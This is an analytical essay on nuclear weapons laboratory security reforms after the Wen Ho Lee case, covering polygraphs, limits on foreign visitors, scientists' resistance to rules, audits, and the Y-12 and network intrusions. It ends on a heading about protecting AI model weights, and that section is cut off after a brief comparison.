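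Nobody can use the results of DOE's polygraph screening to calculate how well it worked, because the agencies that used polygraphs did not collect the necessary data. They had not even agreed whether the test was meant to find spies or to obtain admissions of violations, however minor.

### How DOE narrowed the program

In April 2003, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed keeping the existing program despite the Council's findings, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. He argued that DOE already used the test only to prompt further investigation, as the Council had recommended. Senator Jeff Bingaman replied that false confidence in polygraphs "can be the real danger to national security." Senator Pete Domenici also urged DOE to reconsider.

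DOE changed course in stages. That September McSlarrow proposed testing only people with regular access to the most sensitive information, plus a random sample of others. The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) went further and ended routine screening without a specific cause. People in high-risk jobs now had a counterintelligence evaluation every five years, which began with a review of their personnel files. They had to take a polygraph only in certain cases:

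- The evaluation found signs of hidden foreign ties.
- They were going to work with or at another agency that required the test.
- DOE selected them at random.
- DOE was investigating a specific incident.

DOE kept random tests partly because the Council had suggested they deter people better than predictable ones. DOE could not punish someone or take away their access to secrets solely because they had failed a test or had an inconclusive result.

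This was a better design than mass screening. If officials already have evidence of a hidden foreign relationship, the person is much more likely to be a spy even before the test, so a failed test is stronger evidence. Failing a random test is still weak evidence, but random testing affects far fewer people than mass screening.

DOE kept the same basic system for the next two decades. As of August 12, 2026, the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still allowed DOE to select people at random for polygraph testing, including system administrators of classified computers. Including administrators is sensible because diskless computing gave them much more power over the laboratories' secrets.

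### What auditors found about foreign visitors

The weapons laboratories have worked with foreign scientists since the Manhattan Project. Even the Rudman panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted this to continue. It wrote that the laboratories owed much of their vitality to drawing talent from the widest possible pool, including immigrants, and it wanted them to keep up unclassified contacts with other scientists.

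The number of visits grew quickly, especially from "sensitive" countries, those on a DOE list whose citizens receive extra scrutiny. The Rudman panel's report gave these figures for the weapons laboratories:

| Period | Foreign visitors per year | From sensitive countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1980s | 3,800 | 500 |
| Mid-1990s | 5,900 | More than 1,600 |
| 1998 | 7,600 | About 2,600 |

In roughly ten years, the total doubled and the number from sensitive countries grew about fivefold.

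GAO audited the program in 1988 and found that DOE often did not know whom it was admitting. Of the 637 visitors from sensitive countries that GAO examined, about 10 percent had ties to foreign organizations suspected of nuclear weapons work, and DOE had not asked for background information on them before they came. In three cases, DOE had let in visitors who may have been foreign agents. Scientists who hosted visitors were supposed to report on each visit within 30 days, but few did, and some never reported.

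DOE lacked even a central list of visitors in 1990. By 1992 it had a database, but the laboratories often failed to use it, and each built its own system.

In 1988 DOE required a background check for every visitor from a communist country, but by 1996 it required checks only for people from sensitive countries who would enter secure areas or discuss sensitive subjects. Los Alamos and Sandia had also been skipping many checks since 1994, with DOE's permission. In 1997 GAO reported that suspected foreign intelligence agents had entered laboratories without officials knowing their backgrounds. It also found that DOE had no clear criteria for what made a subject sensitive, so laboratories could not reliably tell which visitors to check.

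GAO returned in 1998 and found that some foreign visitors could enter buildings unescorted and after hours.

These audits strongly support background checks, which compare a visitor's name with FBI and intelligence records. The checks are fairly cheap, and they would probably have flagged some of the suspicious visitors GAO found. But they can only identify people the government already has reason to suspect, so a newly recruited spy with a clean record would pass.

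The evidence that visitors stole secrets is much weaker. The Cox Committee had not shown any such losses, and Panofsky wrote that a review by the Energy Secretary's advisory board suggested the same. Still, DOE had kept poor records of who visited and what they discussed, so some losses could have gone unnoticed.

### The moratorium of 1999

The law that created NNSA in October 1999 also temporarily barred citizens of sensitive countries from the nonpublic areas of the weapons laboratories. The ban would last until the heads of DOE counterintelligence, the FBI and the CIA certified that the safeguards were adequate. After that, visitors from these countries would still need a background check.

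Congress exempted from the ban foreign citizens who already worked at the laboratories and had undergone a background review, as well as people whose visits were important to a program under an international agreement. The Energy Secretary could admit others case by case if their visits served national security.

The exception for international programs was important because American laboratory scientists were helping Russia, and to a lesser extent China, guard their nuclear materials against theft. Panofsky feared that broad restrictions would interfere with this work, which he thought mattered more to American security than the damage alleged in the Cox report. There seems to be no public count of the visits or joint projects the moratorium prevented.

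### From background checks to bans by nationality

In December 2024 Congress moved toward a lasting ban on admitting citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to NNSA laboratories, which would begin on April 15, 2025 (Ambrose, 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). Lawmakers did not adopt Senator Marco Rubio's proposal to extend the ban to all of DOE's national laboratories.

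When The Washington Times (2025) reported in December 2025 on restrictions in the latest defense act, it described them as new. In fact, the act placed the existing ban in a new part of federal law. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors* gives the current rules:

| Visitor | Rule for nonpublic areas that support NNSA's work |
| --- | --- |
| Citizen or agent of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Barred without a waiver |
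| Citizen or agent of another sensitive country | Background check |
| US citizen or permanent resident | Exempt |
| International nuclear inspector | Exempt |
| Participant in certain exchanges on nonproliferation or counterterrorism | Exempt |

The rules also cover weapons plants and some sites that work on naval nuclear propulsion. To waive the ban, the Energy Secretary must certify to Congress at least 30 days in advance that the visit serves national security and will not reveal secrets. The background check must also have found no previously unreported ties to the other country's military or intelligence services.

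Despite the ban, DOE can still admit foreign scientists to areas of a laboratory's site that do not directly support NNSA's work. Ambrose noted that DOE could divide up facilities used for both weapons work and basic research, such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility.

Some lawmakers want to go much further. The GATE Act would cover all 17 of DOE's national laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries, according to Kredo (2026), in *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, a report in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. DOE and the FBI would have to clear any waiver, and Congress would have to be told of each one within 30 days. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), would also affect people who never visit, because it defines long-term "assignees"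 to include people with access to a laboratory's premises, information or technology.

Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee introduced the Senate version in March 2025. In a June 2026 letter, they gave the Energy Secretary figures for Chinese citizens across all the national laboratories in fiscal year 2025. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reported these as about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs, plus more than 5,000 uses of the laboratories' research facilities, in person or remotely.

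These figures show how much collaboration a wider ban could end, but they do not measure the spying it would prevent. Most of the 17 laboratories do not design weapons, and the senators' figures count access rather than thefts. A ban by nationality works like a screening test that every Chinese citizen fails, so it would keep out any who came to spy along with a much larger number who probably did not.

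Limits on foreign visitors would miss American citizens such as Peter Lee, who gave away secrets on trips to China. Visits can also help investigators, as when a Chinese weapons scientist's trip to Los Alamos exposed Wen Ho Lee's unreported contact with him.

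## Why did scientists resist, and were they right?

Many laboratory scientists opposed polygraph tests and limits on foreign visitors, and complained about much of the rest of the security program. Officials in Washington often attributed this to arrogance, while the scientists blamed badly designed rules. Some reviewers pointed to a conflict between secrecy and research, or to managers who gained little from good security. I think the scientists were right about many of the rules. But it was mostly managers who left known faults unfixed, and their incentives explain that better than anyone's personality.

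### Were the scientists arrogant?

Many officials told the Rudman panel that the weapons laboratories' culture made security rules hard to enforce, and the trait they mentioned most was arrogance. The panel was not surprised that nuclear physicists resented rules from administrators who only vaguely understood their research and soon left their jobs.

Critics repeated the charge in 2004, when Los Alamos thought it had lost two disks. Some employees had bumper stickers that read "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone." In the Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Lab's 'Cowboy Culture'* (2004), Robert Foley, who oversaw the laboratories for the University of California, compared the staff to schoolchildren who think it is cool to defy authority. A former FBI agent who had investigated Wen Ho Lee said the scientists disregarded security precautions.

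Livermore had fewer scandals than Los Alamos, although the same university ran both laboratories and both designed weapons. This counts against the explanation that physicists were too arrogant to follow rules. Foley thought Los Alamos was different because it was so isolated. Others pointed to Livermore's persistent local watchdog group and to the protection Los Alamos got from New Mexico's members of Congress. In July 2004 Senator Pete Domenici acknowledged that he had been wrong to shield the laboratory for years. But fewer scandals did not always mean better security, since inspectors rated Livermore below Los Alamos in 1999.

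In *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?*, Holian (2004), a physicist at the laboratory, tried to test the charge using injury rates, because he had only anecdotes about security. He argued that people who work carefully probably also handle secrets carefully. By his count, Los Alamos had led comparable DOE laboratories in safety since 2000. McAtee (2005), the laboratory's head of safety, replied in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* that the injury rate had fallen from 6.0 per 100 person-years in 1996 to 1.5 in 2001, but had since risen. In July 2004 it was 1.9, slightly above the average of 1.7 for DOE's research contractors.

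Los Alamos therefore looks fairly ordinary on workplace safety. This is weak evidence about security, since someone who is careful with a laser can still be careless with a disk. Holian had a better argument when he noted that Sandia and DOE's own Albuquerque office had also lost track of classified media, and nobody had accused them of having a cowboy culture.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied weapons scientists, gave a more believable description in *Secret costs* (Morgan, 2000). He thought every scientist at the laboratory occasionally cut corners on security, but he knew of nobody there who defended Lee's copying.

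### Did secrecy get in the way of science?

The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) estimated that 70 to 75 percent of the weapons laboratories' work was unclassified. DOE's laboratories did 1 to 2 percent of the world's research and development, so they depended heavily on work done elsewhere. Because the United States no longer tested nuclear weapons, designers needed the latest advances in computing, materials and lasers to judge whether old warheads still worked.

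Open research also helped the laboratories recruit. The physicist David Albright said in *Security imperils research at govt. labs* (Bourge, 2002) that scientists had become unwilling to take classified work unless they could also do unclassified research, which was generally better for their careers.

But the conflict between openness and secrecy is narrower than it sounds. The National Academies argued that spies mostly want detailed designs and manufacturing know-how, while scientists mostly need to discuss basic research. Chip companies already shared research on materials while keeping each chip's design secret. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the Rudman panel, told the Senate that openness and secrecy were in tension but "not in irreconcilable conflict," according to AIP's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999). The debate continues in Europe, where ISDP (2026), a Stockholm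 think tank, criticizes the slogan "as open as possible and as closed as necessary" for implying that more openness must mean less security.

The needs of science are a good explanation for opposition to limits on travel and foreign collaborators, but not for resistance to firewalls or decent passwords, which don't stop physicists from publishing.

### Rules that made no sense

Staff at Los Alamos had to turn off their computers and lock their safes every time they left for the bathroom, according to Morgan. Baker and Hamilton found employees who could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. Rules changed often, sometimes within a single unit, and managers did not consult the people who had to follow them. "If you give nerds absurd guidance it won't work," one employee said.

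Scientists also had trouble telling what they were supposed to protect. DOE used a category called "sensitive unclassified information," which a later commission said had "no usable definition," according to Secrecy News' *Science and Security in the 21st Century* (2002). Laboratories responded by inventing their own labels. Albright thought the government also classified far too much, which made people cynical and led them to treat the most sensitive secrets like information that should never have been secret.

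Some staff wanted stricter rules. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that the laboratory had objected to all the recent relaxations of security. Another wanted to keep people with a lower-level clearance out of the building so that colleagues could speak freely. Jim Danneskiold, the laboratory's spokesman, said the laboratory would probably welcome a return to strict accountability, which required staff to sign every secret document in and out. The government had dropped that system in the early 1990s. Danneskiold had good reason to say this during a scandal, but the employees were speaking anonymously.

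### What managers and security officials were afraid of

Fixing a security fault could delay research, and laboratory managers who ignored one usually faced no consequences because security barely counted in DOE's evaluations of the university. This is probably the best explanation for faults that lasted for years, such as the poorly separated networks at Los Alamos. Arrogance among physicists is a weaker explanation, because an individual physicist could not have decided whether to rebuild a network.

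Security officials had more reason to add rules than to remove them, even when adding them was a mistake. Albright said they resisted plans to concentrate on the most important secrets because they did not want Congress to ask why they had failed to stop every leak. They were unlikely to face a hearing about a rule that wasted scientists' time.

### The Hamre Commission

In October 2000 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson set up the Commission on Science and Security under John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, to study how the laboratories could do good science and protect secrets. Its 19 members included a former CIA director and the first Energy Secretary, according to AIP's *Recommendations For Improving Security at DOE Labs* (2002). In May 2002 the commission reported that DOE's policies put both its security and its science at risk.

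The commission found that scientists and security staff had stopped trusting each other. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre wrote that security staff thought scientists did not appreciate the threat and would protect secrets only if given detailed rules. Scientists thought security staff cared more about proving compliance than about protecting secrets.

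The commission found that scientists and security officials disagreed about practical matters, such as which risks were serious and how to reduce them. It met no scientist who thought secrets were unimportant and no security official who thought scientists should avoid outside colleagues, though few people would have admitted either view to a commission.

The commission's main remedy was to make each laboratory director both chief scientist and chief security officer, with full authority over both jobs and strict accountability for the results. Scientists and security staff would write policy together on a new council. The commission also wanted DOE to leave room for judgment in its "zero tolerance" policy and to use polygraphs mainly in investigations.

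DOE said it had begun carrying out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations. But the first accomplishments that DOE (2002) listed were a memorandum, a report to Congress and a system of policy letters. Witkowsky, the commission's director, wrote in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that it was too early to measure any results. Philip Coyle, a former Livermore manager, warned that the plan would fail if DOE simply added new rules to the old ones.

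### High fences around narrow areas

Hamre described DOE's secrets as a few sensitive "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified science. He thought that by trying to guard the whole ocean, DOE would fail to protect the islands. The National Academies had similarly recommended "high fences around narrow areas" in 1999.

The commission called this risk-based security. A laboratory first ranks its assets by how much damage their loss would do. It then works out who might want each one and how they could get it. Finally, it compares ways to spend its next dollar on security, counts lost research time against each, and chooses the one that reduces the danger most. A laboratory might then spend more to guard a library of weapons codes and stop checking visitors to an astronomy seminar. The commission found that DOE had no department-wide method for any of this, so its security spending had "no underlying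 rationale."

One objection is that a rival can assemble a secret from pieces of open information that are harmless on their own. This may have happened with China's warheads, since the US government could not determine how much China had learned by spying and how much from open sources.

Baker and Hamilton saw a similar problem with the hard drives that went missing in 2000. Many officials thought the individual documents were correctly classified as Secret, but having so many in one place made their loss much more dangerous. Baker and Hamilton wanted DOE to encrypt such collections and classify them by their combined sensitivity.

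I think the objection justifies restricting collections of data but not every part of them, since DOE's laboratories could not stop a rival from reading the other 98 percent of the world's research. The harder problem is noticing which combinations are dangerous. The commission wanted counterintelligence staff to look for patterns across many visits and contacts, which could help, but it found that they lacked the analysts to do so.

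### Did the crackdown drive scientists away?

There are some figures on departures. The annual rate at the leading government laboratories had traditionally been about 4 percent, according to Hafner (2000), in *Commercial News*, but it was much higher in some groups by 2000:

| Group | Departure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Some Sandia computing groups | 11% |
| Parts of Livermore | 12% |
| Advanced Computing Laboratory, Los Alamos | 41% |

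The Los Alamos figure covers 14 of 34 employees and includes some who were still preparing to leave. Dave Rakestraw, who had left Sandia to help start a company, told Hafner that Lee's prosecution had affected Sandia and other laboratories. But this was also the height of the technology boom, when private companies offered senior scientists 50 percent more pay, plus stock options. NASA's research center in Silicon Valley, which had no spy scandal, was also losing engineers. The crackdown may help explain why the departure rate was so high in the Los Alamos group, though the group was small.

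Recruitment figures are just as hard to interpret. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat*, Danneskiold said in September 2000 that neither the number nor the quality of applicants had fallen. But more people were turning down offers, and almost no Asian or Asian American candidates were accepting the best positions. The same month, Domenici (2000), in *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2001*, told the Senate that recruitment of the best scientists was at an all-time low. He blamed travel limits and research cuts as well as the investigations, and was asking for more money for laboratories in his own state.

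Los Alamos stopped hiring foreign citizens in November 1999. Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000) reported that this had little effect on postdoctoral hiring, because only 3 of the 56 applicants in December were foreign. That number may have been low because foreign scientists had already stopped applying. The laboratory's *Report on Foreign National Involvement* (2001), which its senior scientists first wrote in June 1999, described an advertisement for a fellow in nuclear materials that drew 24 applicants, none of them US citizens.

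The best evidence against a lasting exodus is a 2005 GAO report, which found that from fiscal year 2000 through 2003, the eight facilities in the weapons complex hired an average of 69 percent more critically skilled workers than they lost. Almost all of the 20 managers GAO interviewed thought they had the people they needed. The main hiring problems they described were security clearances that took one to two years and a shortage of US citizens with the right training. The hiring figures don't show whether the new employees were as good as those who left, and they stop before the 2004 stand-down.

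Nobody can separate the effects of security from those of pay, because the laboratories' overseers did not collect the necessary information. In 2024, GAO found that NNSA still did not gather exit survey results.

Almost all the evidence on collaboration is testimony. Joe Thompson, a Los Alamos physicist who did unclassified research, told The Christian Science Monitor that one foreign scientist had left his group, he had withdrawn a job offer to another, and a project with Russian scientists was on hold indefinitely (*After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*). There seems to be no count of how many projects ended this way.

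### How staff responded to threats

Accounts of low morale are numerous and consistent. Employees told Baker and Hamilton that oversight officials had gone from partners to policemen within a year. One said the most secure way to work was not to work at all.

In 2004 the director of Los Alamos, Pete Nanos, told employees who thought the rules were silly to resign, and said he would restart the laboratory with ten people if he had to. Keinigs, a physicist who had spent 21 years in his division, disagreed that a bad culture had caused the incidents and described a deepening divide at the laboratory. Staff trusted management so little that rumors spread when many of them did not receive the magazine issue containing Holian's article, according to Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management*. Besides Nanos's threats, worry about pensions also lowered morale,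 because the university might lose its contract.

### What staff accepted and what they fought

The laboratories opposed only some security measures. A Sandia official acknowledged to Sandia Lab News that the laboratory had become somewhat lax about need to know, and said the three laboratories had begun working together on computer security. The table gives my judgment of the objections to other measures.

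| Measure | Reaction | Was the objection sound? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing secret documents in and out | Los Alamos spokesman welcomed it | No objection |
| Firewall at Los Alamos | Managers called it inconvenient | No |
| Computers without floppy disk drives | Staff found it hard to move work between machines | Partly |
| Shutting down computers for bathroom breaks | Staff could not finish long calculations | Yes |
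| Polygraph screening | 466 people signed an online petition | Mostly |
| "Zero tolerance" for mistakes | Staff became afraid to report problems | Yes |

Staff were more willing to accept a measure if they could see which secret it protected and could still do their jobs. They fought measures that treated them as suspects or stopped their work for no clear benefit. Inconvenience does not explain this pattern, because staff accepted the chore of signing for every document.

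The removal of floppy drives is harder to judge, because it did protect secrets. The staff's complaint was still useful, since it pointed out a problem that X Division's better-designed terminals later solved.

### Had polite consultation already failed?

Officials who favored harsh enforcement could reply that DOE had already tried persuasion without success. The Rudman panel had found more than 25 years of reports full of "stern, almost pleading, entreaties for change." A year later, its chairman said DOE had still done little of what the panel recommended, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). When a later commission blamed the laboratories' problems on excessive oversight, POGO replied in *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* that they still needed strong oversight.

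They were right that recommendations without penalties had failed. But those recommendations had gone mainly to DOE officials and laboratory managers, and officials often wrote the rules without asking the scientists who had to follow them. The failure is therefore little evidence against consulting scientists.

Pressure on managers got results. Los Alamos, for example, quickly improved its protection of weapons parts after the 1999 scandal. Threatening individual scientists achieved less and made them more reluctant to report mistakes. DOE could have given managers firm deadlines, with penalties for missing them, while letting scientists help decide how to meet the deadlines.

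## Did security improve, and how many years did it take?

By about 2008, a Los Alamos employee could no longer easily copy a library of weapons codes onto tapes and carry them out of the building, as Wen Ho Lee had done. This was a real improvement, but it came more than nine years after the Rudman panel's warning, and most of the other main reforms took longer. The record elsewhere in the weapons complex is more mixed, and much of the evidence is secret.

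### From first warning to working measure

| Measure | First clear warning | Order | In working form | Years from warning to order | Years from order to working form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterintelligence program | 1988 | February 1998 | October 1999 | About 10 | 1.7 |
| New agency (NNSA) | December 1990 | October 1999 | December 2002 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Foreign visitor controls | 1988 | October 1999 | 2004 | About 11 | About 5 |
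| Diskless computing | June 1999 | May 2004 | September 2008 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Polygraph tests | None | February 1998 | October 2006 | | 8.7 |

The 1988 warning came from GAO's audit of foreign visitors, which also led to DOE's first attempt at a counterintelligence program. The 1990 warning came from Energy Secretary James Watkins's task force. Polygraphs have no warning date because the dispute over them began when PDD-61 directed DOE to consider them. "Working form" means that a measure had its staff or lasting rules in place, whether or not it stopped any spies.

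Several of these dates are debatable. There seems to be no public confirmation that Los Alamos met its September 2008 deadline for diskless computing. The total would be 22 years if counted from the inspectors' 1986 warning about moving classified files rather than from the Rudman panel's warning. NNSA could be counted as working from March 2000, when it opened, rather than from December 2002, when it abolished its operations offices.

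Jeremy Ison, a DOE official, told a House committee that DOE first issued its standing order on foreign visits in 2004 (*Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison*, 2026). Laboratories did not always follow it. Some officials had not checked that visitors had valid passports and visas, according to an inspector general's report from Samuel Bodman's time as Energy Secretary (2005 to 2009), which Lobsenz described in the trade publication Defense Daily.

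For the four measures that began with a warning, more than half of the total time passed before the order. Part of that delay came from having to repeat abandoned reforms rather than from indecision. DOE tightened its visitor checks in 1988 but let two laboratories skip many of them in 1994.

After the orders, the measures were delayed for different reasons. The counterintelligence program needed people and signatures but very little technology. Disputes over authority caused almost all of NNSA's delays. Only diskless computing needed a lot of technical work, and even there, slightly more time passed before Abraham's announcement than after it.

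Some of the delay was useful. The long argument over polygraphs produced a narrower and more sensible program, and terminals were probably better in 2008 than in 2000. But waiting was also risky. POGO's 2001 report *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* called for "media-less computing" and said that stealing weapons data was still "virtually as easy" for an insider as it had been during the Los Alamos controversy. It described a device the size of a Game Boy that could copy the equivalent of 1,100 floppy disks in 3 minutes and 14 seconds, fast enough to copy everything Lee took in about two minutes.

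### Why incident counts mislead

Security incident counts at Los Alamos from before and after the reforms can't show by themselves whether security improved, because they measure different things. In one year in the late 1990s, the laboratory recorded 45 compromises and infractions, and an infraction can be a broken rule that exposes nothing. GAO counted 57 incidents between October 2002 and June 2007, about 12 a year, but included only those that compromised classified information or might have done so.

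Even a consistent count would depend on how many lapses the laboratory noticed. Suppose a laboratory has 100 lapses a year and detects 20 of them. After a reform it has 60 lapses and detects half, so its count rises from 20 to 30 even though its security has improved. A count can also fall while security gets worse if employees are afraid to report mistakes, as some at Los Alamos were. Lee's copying in 1993 and 1994 would not have appeared in an incident count for those years, because nobody investigated the software's alerts.

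Seriousness labels have a similar problem, because they reflect what a loss could have meant, even if nothing reached an outsider. Most of the 57 incidents were in the most serious category, including the 2006 thumb drive theft and a case in which Los Alamos could not account for nine disks and other items after a move. DOE concluded that staff had probably destroyed those items before the move.

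Official ratings can be just as unreliable. In 2007 an NNSA survey gave Livermore the highest possible rating for security performance. Six months later, in April 2008, DOE's independent inspectors staged a mock terrorist attack there and gave the laboratory the lowest possible rating in two areas, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2008). Livermore and NNSA officials acknowledged that the guards performed poorly partly because of a lack of thorough testing. The company running Livermore later said that a new inspection had confirmed improvements, according to Lobsenz.

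Tests like the mock attack are better evidence than incident counts or paperwork reviews, because the inspectors try to defeat the defenses. The number of faults that reappear from one inspection to the next is also useful evidence.

### GAO's doubts in 2008

In June 2008 GAO reported that Los Alamos had more than two dozen projects underway to reduce, consolidate and better protect its classified materials. But it doubted that the improvements would last. The laboratory and NNSA were relying on three arrangements:

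- **The Energy Secretary's order after the 2006 theft.** The work that Los Alamos had proposed under it would end in December 2008.
- **A "Contractor Assurance System."** The contractor would use it to measure its own performance and bring problems to managers' attention. It was not fully in place, and its measures might not work well.
- **NNSA's annual evaluation of the contractor.** The evaluation helped set the contractor's fee, but it did not sufficiently reward long-term improvements in security.

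GAO recommended a long-term security plan that covered every known weakness, with meaningful payments for carrying it out.

It had good reasons for doubt. The improvements after the 2004 stand-down had not prevented the 2006 theft. Los Alamos also had about 60,000 classified weapons parts and had not completely solved the problem of parts stored in unapproved containers. In 1999, inspectors had praised the laboratory's rapid progress in protecting such parts, but in July 2007 DOE's inspector general found that it was still not tracking all of them. NNSA's local office, which was supposed to notice such problems, may not have had enough trained staff.

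### The break-in at Y-12

Los Alamos does not seem to have had another public scandal over classified disks as big as those in 2000, 2004 and 2006. The most embarrassing failure of the next few years happened at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for weapons.

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the building at Y-12 where highly enriched uranium was stored. They painted slogans, splashed blood on the walls and hammered on the concrete, but did not get inside.

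Gregory Friedman, DOE's inspector general, found that the plant's defenses had failed in several ways at once. A camera that could have shown the intruders had been broken for months. The alarm system produced so many false alarms that guards had become used to them. Some guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The contractor that ran the plant and the one that supplied the guards communicated poorly.

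Federal officials at Y-12 knew about the backlog of broken equipment. Some told Friedman they thought they could not intervene, because NNSA now relied on contractors to monitor themselves. The same general approach had worried GAO at Los Alamos four years earlier.

Y-12 is not a weapons laboratory, and the break-in is weak evidence about the safety of computer files. But the same agency oversaw Y-12 and the laboratories, and physical protection was supposed to be the weapons complex's traditional strength. As early as 2001, POGO reported that defenders failed in more than half of the mock attacks.

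### Two intrusions into office networks

In 2020 Russian intelligence hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which many organizations used to manage their networks. DOE, one of the victims, said the malware had reached only its business networks and had not affected NNSA's national security work.

In July 2025 hackers exploited a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents. Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) reported that a DOE spokesman had confirmed the breach of NNSA's network. Microsoft said that three Chinese groups had been exploiting SharePoint flaws, according to Salem (2025), in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, but this does not establish whether any of them breached NNSA. The hackers reportedly took no classified or sensitive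 data, according to Quartz.

These cases suggest that separating the networks protected classified information, which it had failed to do in Lee's time. But the public must rely mostly on the government's account of what the hackers took, and hackers can also learn useful things, such as who works on what, from ordinary office files.

### Insiders after the reforms

The best-known insider case since 2006 is that of Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2015 for trying to sell nuclear secrets to Venezuela, according to ClearanceJobs (2023). He had dealt with an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. His case shows that an employee's knowledge can remain dangerous for decades after their access ends. Because he left the laboratory in 1988, it is not evidence of whether the later controls on computers and disks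 worked.

DOE recorded about 250 unclassified insider incidents in 2017 and considered about 100 of them serious, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023). Most were accidents, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system.

In 2014 DOE set up a program to combine warning signs from its security, counterintelligence and personnel offices. Such a program might have connected the alerts about Lee's file transfers with the FBI's interest in him. But by 2023 DOE still had not met seven of the government's 26 minimum standards for these programs. It was not monitoring users on all of its classified networks, and it did not know how many stand-alone classified networks it had. NASA specialists helping DOE ended their work early because DOE had made so little progress on their recommendations.

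Divided authority was again part of the trouble. One official was in charge of the program, but a separate counterintelligence office controlled the center that analyzed and responded to incidents. DOE did not put that center under the program's head until December 2024, ten and a half years after starting the program. By spring 2026, DOE had fully carried out five of GAO's seven recommendations. It was still working out how to track outside reviewers' findings and how much money and staff the program needed.

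NNSA fixed other weaknesses faster. In 2022 three of the seven contractors running its sites did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' computer security, although a subcontractor's employee had carried out the 2006 theft. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) made nine recommendations on this and other weaknesses, and NNSA has since carried out all nine, most by September 2024. But closing a recommendation often means that an agency has issued a new policy, which is the kind of progress Christopher Cox distrusted in 1999.

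### What auditors found in 2025 and 2026

According to recent audits, the Department of Energy (DOE) still has trouble making its sites follow central security policy. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) reported that some contractors were checking their systems against outdated requirements. Some sites took instructions on computer security from their local federal office but not from DOE's chief information officer. Others resisted the chief information officer's efforts as "unfunded mandates."

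Inspectors also keep finding the same faults. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) reports that inspectors made 33 findings about DOE's unclassified computer security in fiscal year 2025, and that 13 of them repeated findings from earlier years. Managers at two locations rejected nine of the resulting recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov, inspectors in another annual review found that DOE had resolved only 19 of 63 earlier recommendations. These figures cover unclassified systems across the whole department, so they do not show how well the laboratories protect weapons secrets.

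The government also has fewer people to check on its contractors. DOE lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025. GAO reported in October 2026 that NNSA had its largest workload since the Cold War. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that NNSA lost more staff than it had gained in its recent hiring and cut back its oversight of nuclear material security.

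Visitor controls are now much stricter. To carry out the recent ban on citizens of four countries, NNSA reviewed those who already worked at the three weapons laboratories or wanted access. Ison testified that NNSA revoked access for all but three, who received waivers. The ban was a clear rule with a deadline four months after Congress passed it, and it took months to carry out, whereas earlier visitor controls had taken years. This is evidence that the laboratories complied, but it does not show that they stopped any spying.

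One modest sign of progress is that GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) does not list laboratory security among the three areas where DOE most needs to act. DOE has carried out both of the insider threat recommendations that GAO had designated as priorities.

### Did the weakness only move?

The best argument for the reforms is that they made large thefts harder. After the 2004 stand-down, far fewer people at Los Alamos had direct access to classified disks, and the move to diskless computing then removed the copying equipment from most offices. There seems to be no public case since 2006 of anyone carrying a comparable collection of secrets out of a weapons laboratory.

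Moving secrets from disks to a shared network can reduce the danger, because a laboratory can watch a few dozen administrators far more closely than thousands of employees with disks, provided that it does so. But a system administrator or a user with too much access could still reach the secrets. GAO's 2009 audit of the classified network at Los Alamos supports this concern, as does DOE's later failure to count its stand-alone networks.

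The skeptic's argument is weaker for Y-12 and for the shortage of federal overseers. Guards were failing mock attacks before the computer reforms began, and NNSA's site offices were short of staff in 2005. The reforms neither created nor fixed these weaknesses.

The public cannot determine whether security improved, or how long it took, because much of the evidence is classified or missing. Government reviewers' assessments of DOE's insider threat program from 2016 to 2020 are secret. *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), an audit by DOE's Office of Inspector General, found that the department had no complete list of its information systems, but DOE published only a summary of the audit. The insider threat program produced no annual reports for 2018 through 2021, and there is no consistent count of incidents from before the reforms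 to the present.

The lack of known thefts is weak evidence too, because espionage can take years to discover. The W-88 loss, for example, probably went unconfirmed for at least seven years.

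## Which technical controls would protect AI model weights?

Wen Ho Lee's collection of weapons files, about 800 megabytes, fit on ten tapes. The weights of a leading AI model take up terabytes, more than a thousand times as much, so they take longer to copy and a large transfer is easier to notice. The weapons laboratories lacked this advantage, and it doesn't protect an AI company's research methods, which an engineer can explain in a conversation.

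### How weights differ from warhead designs

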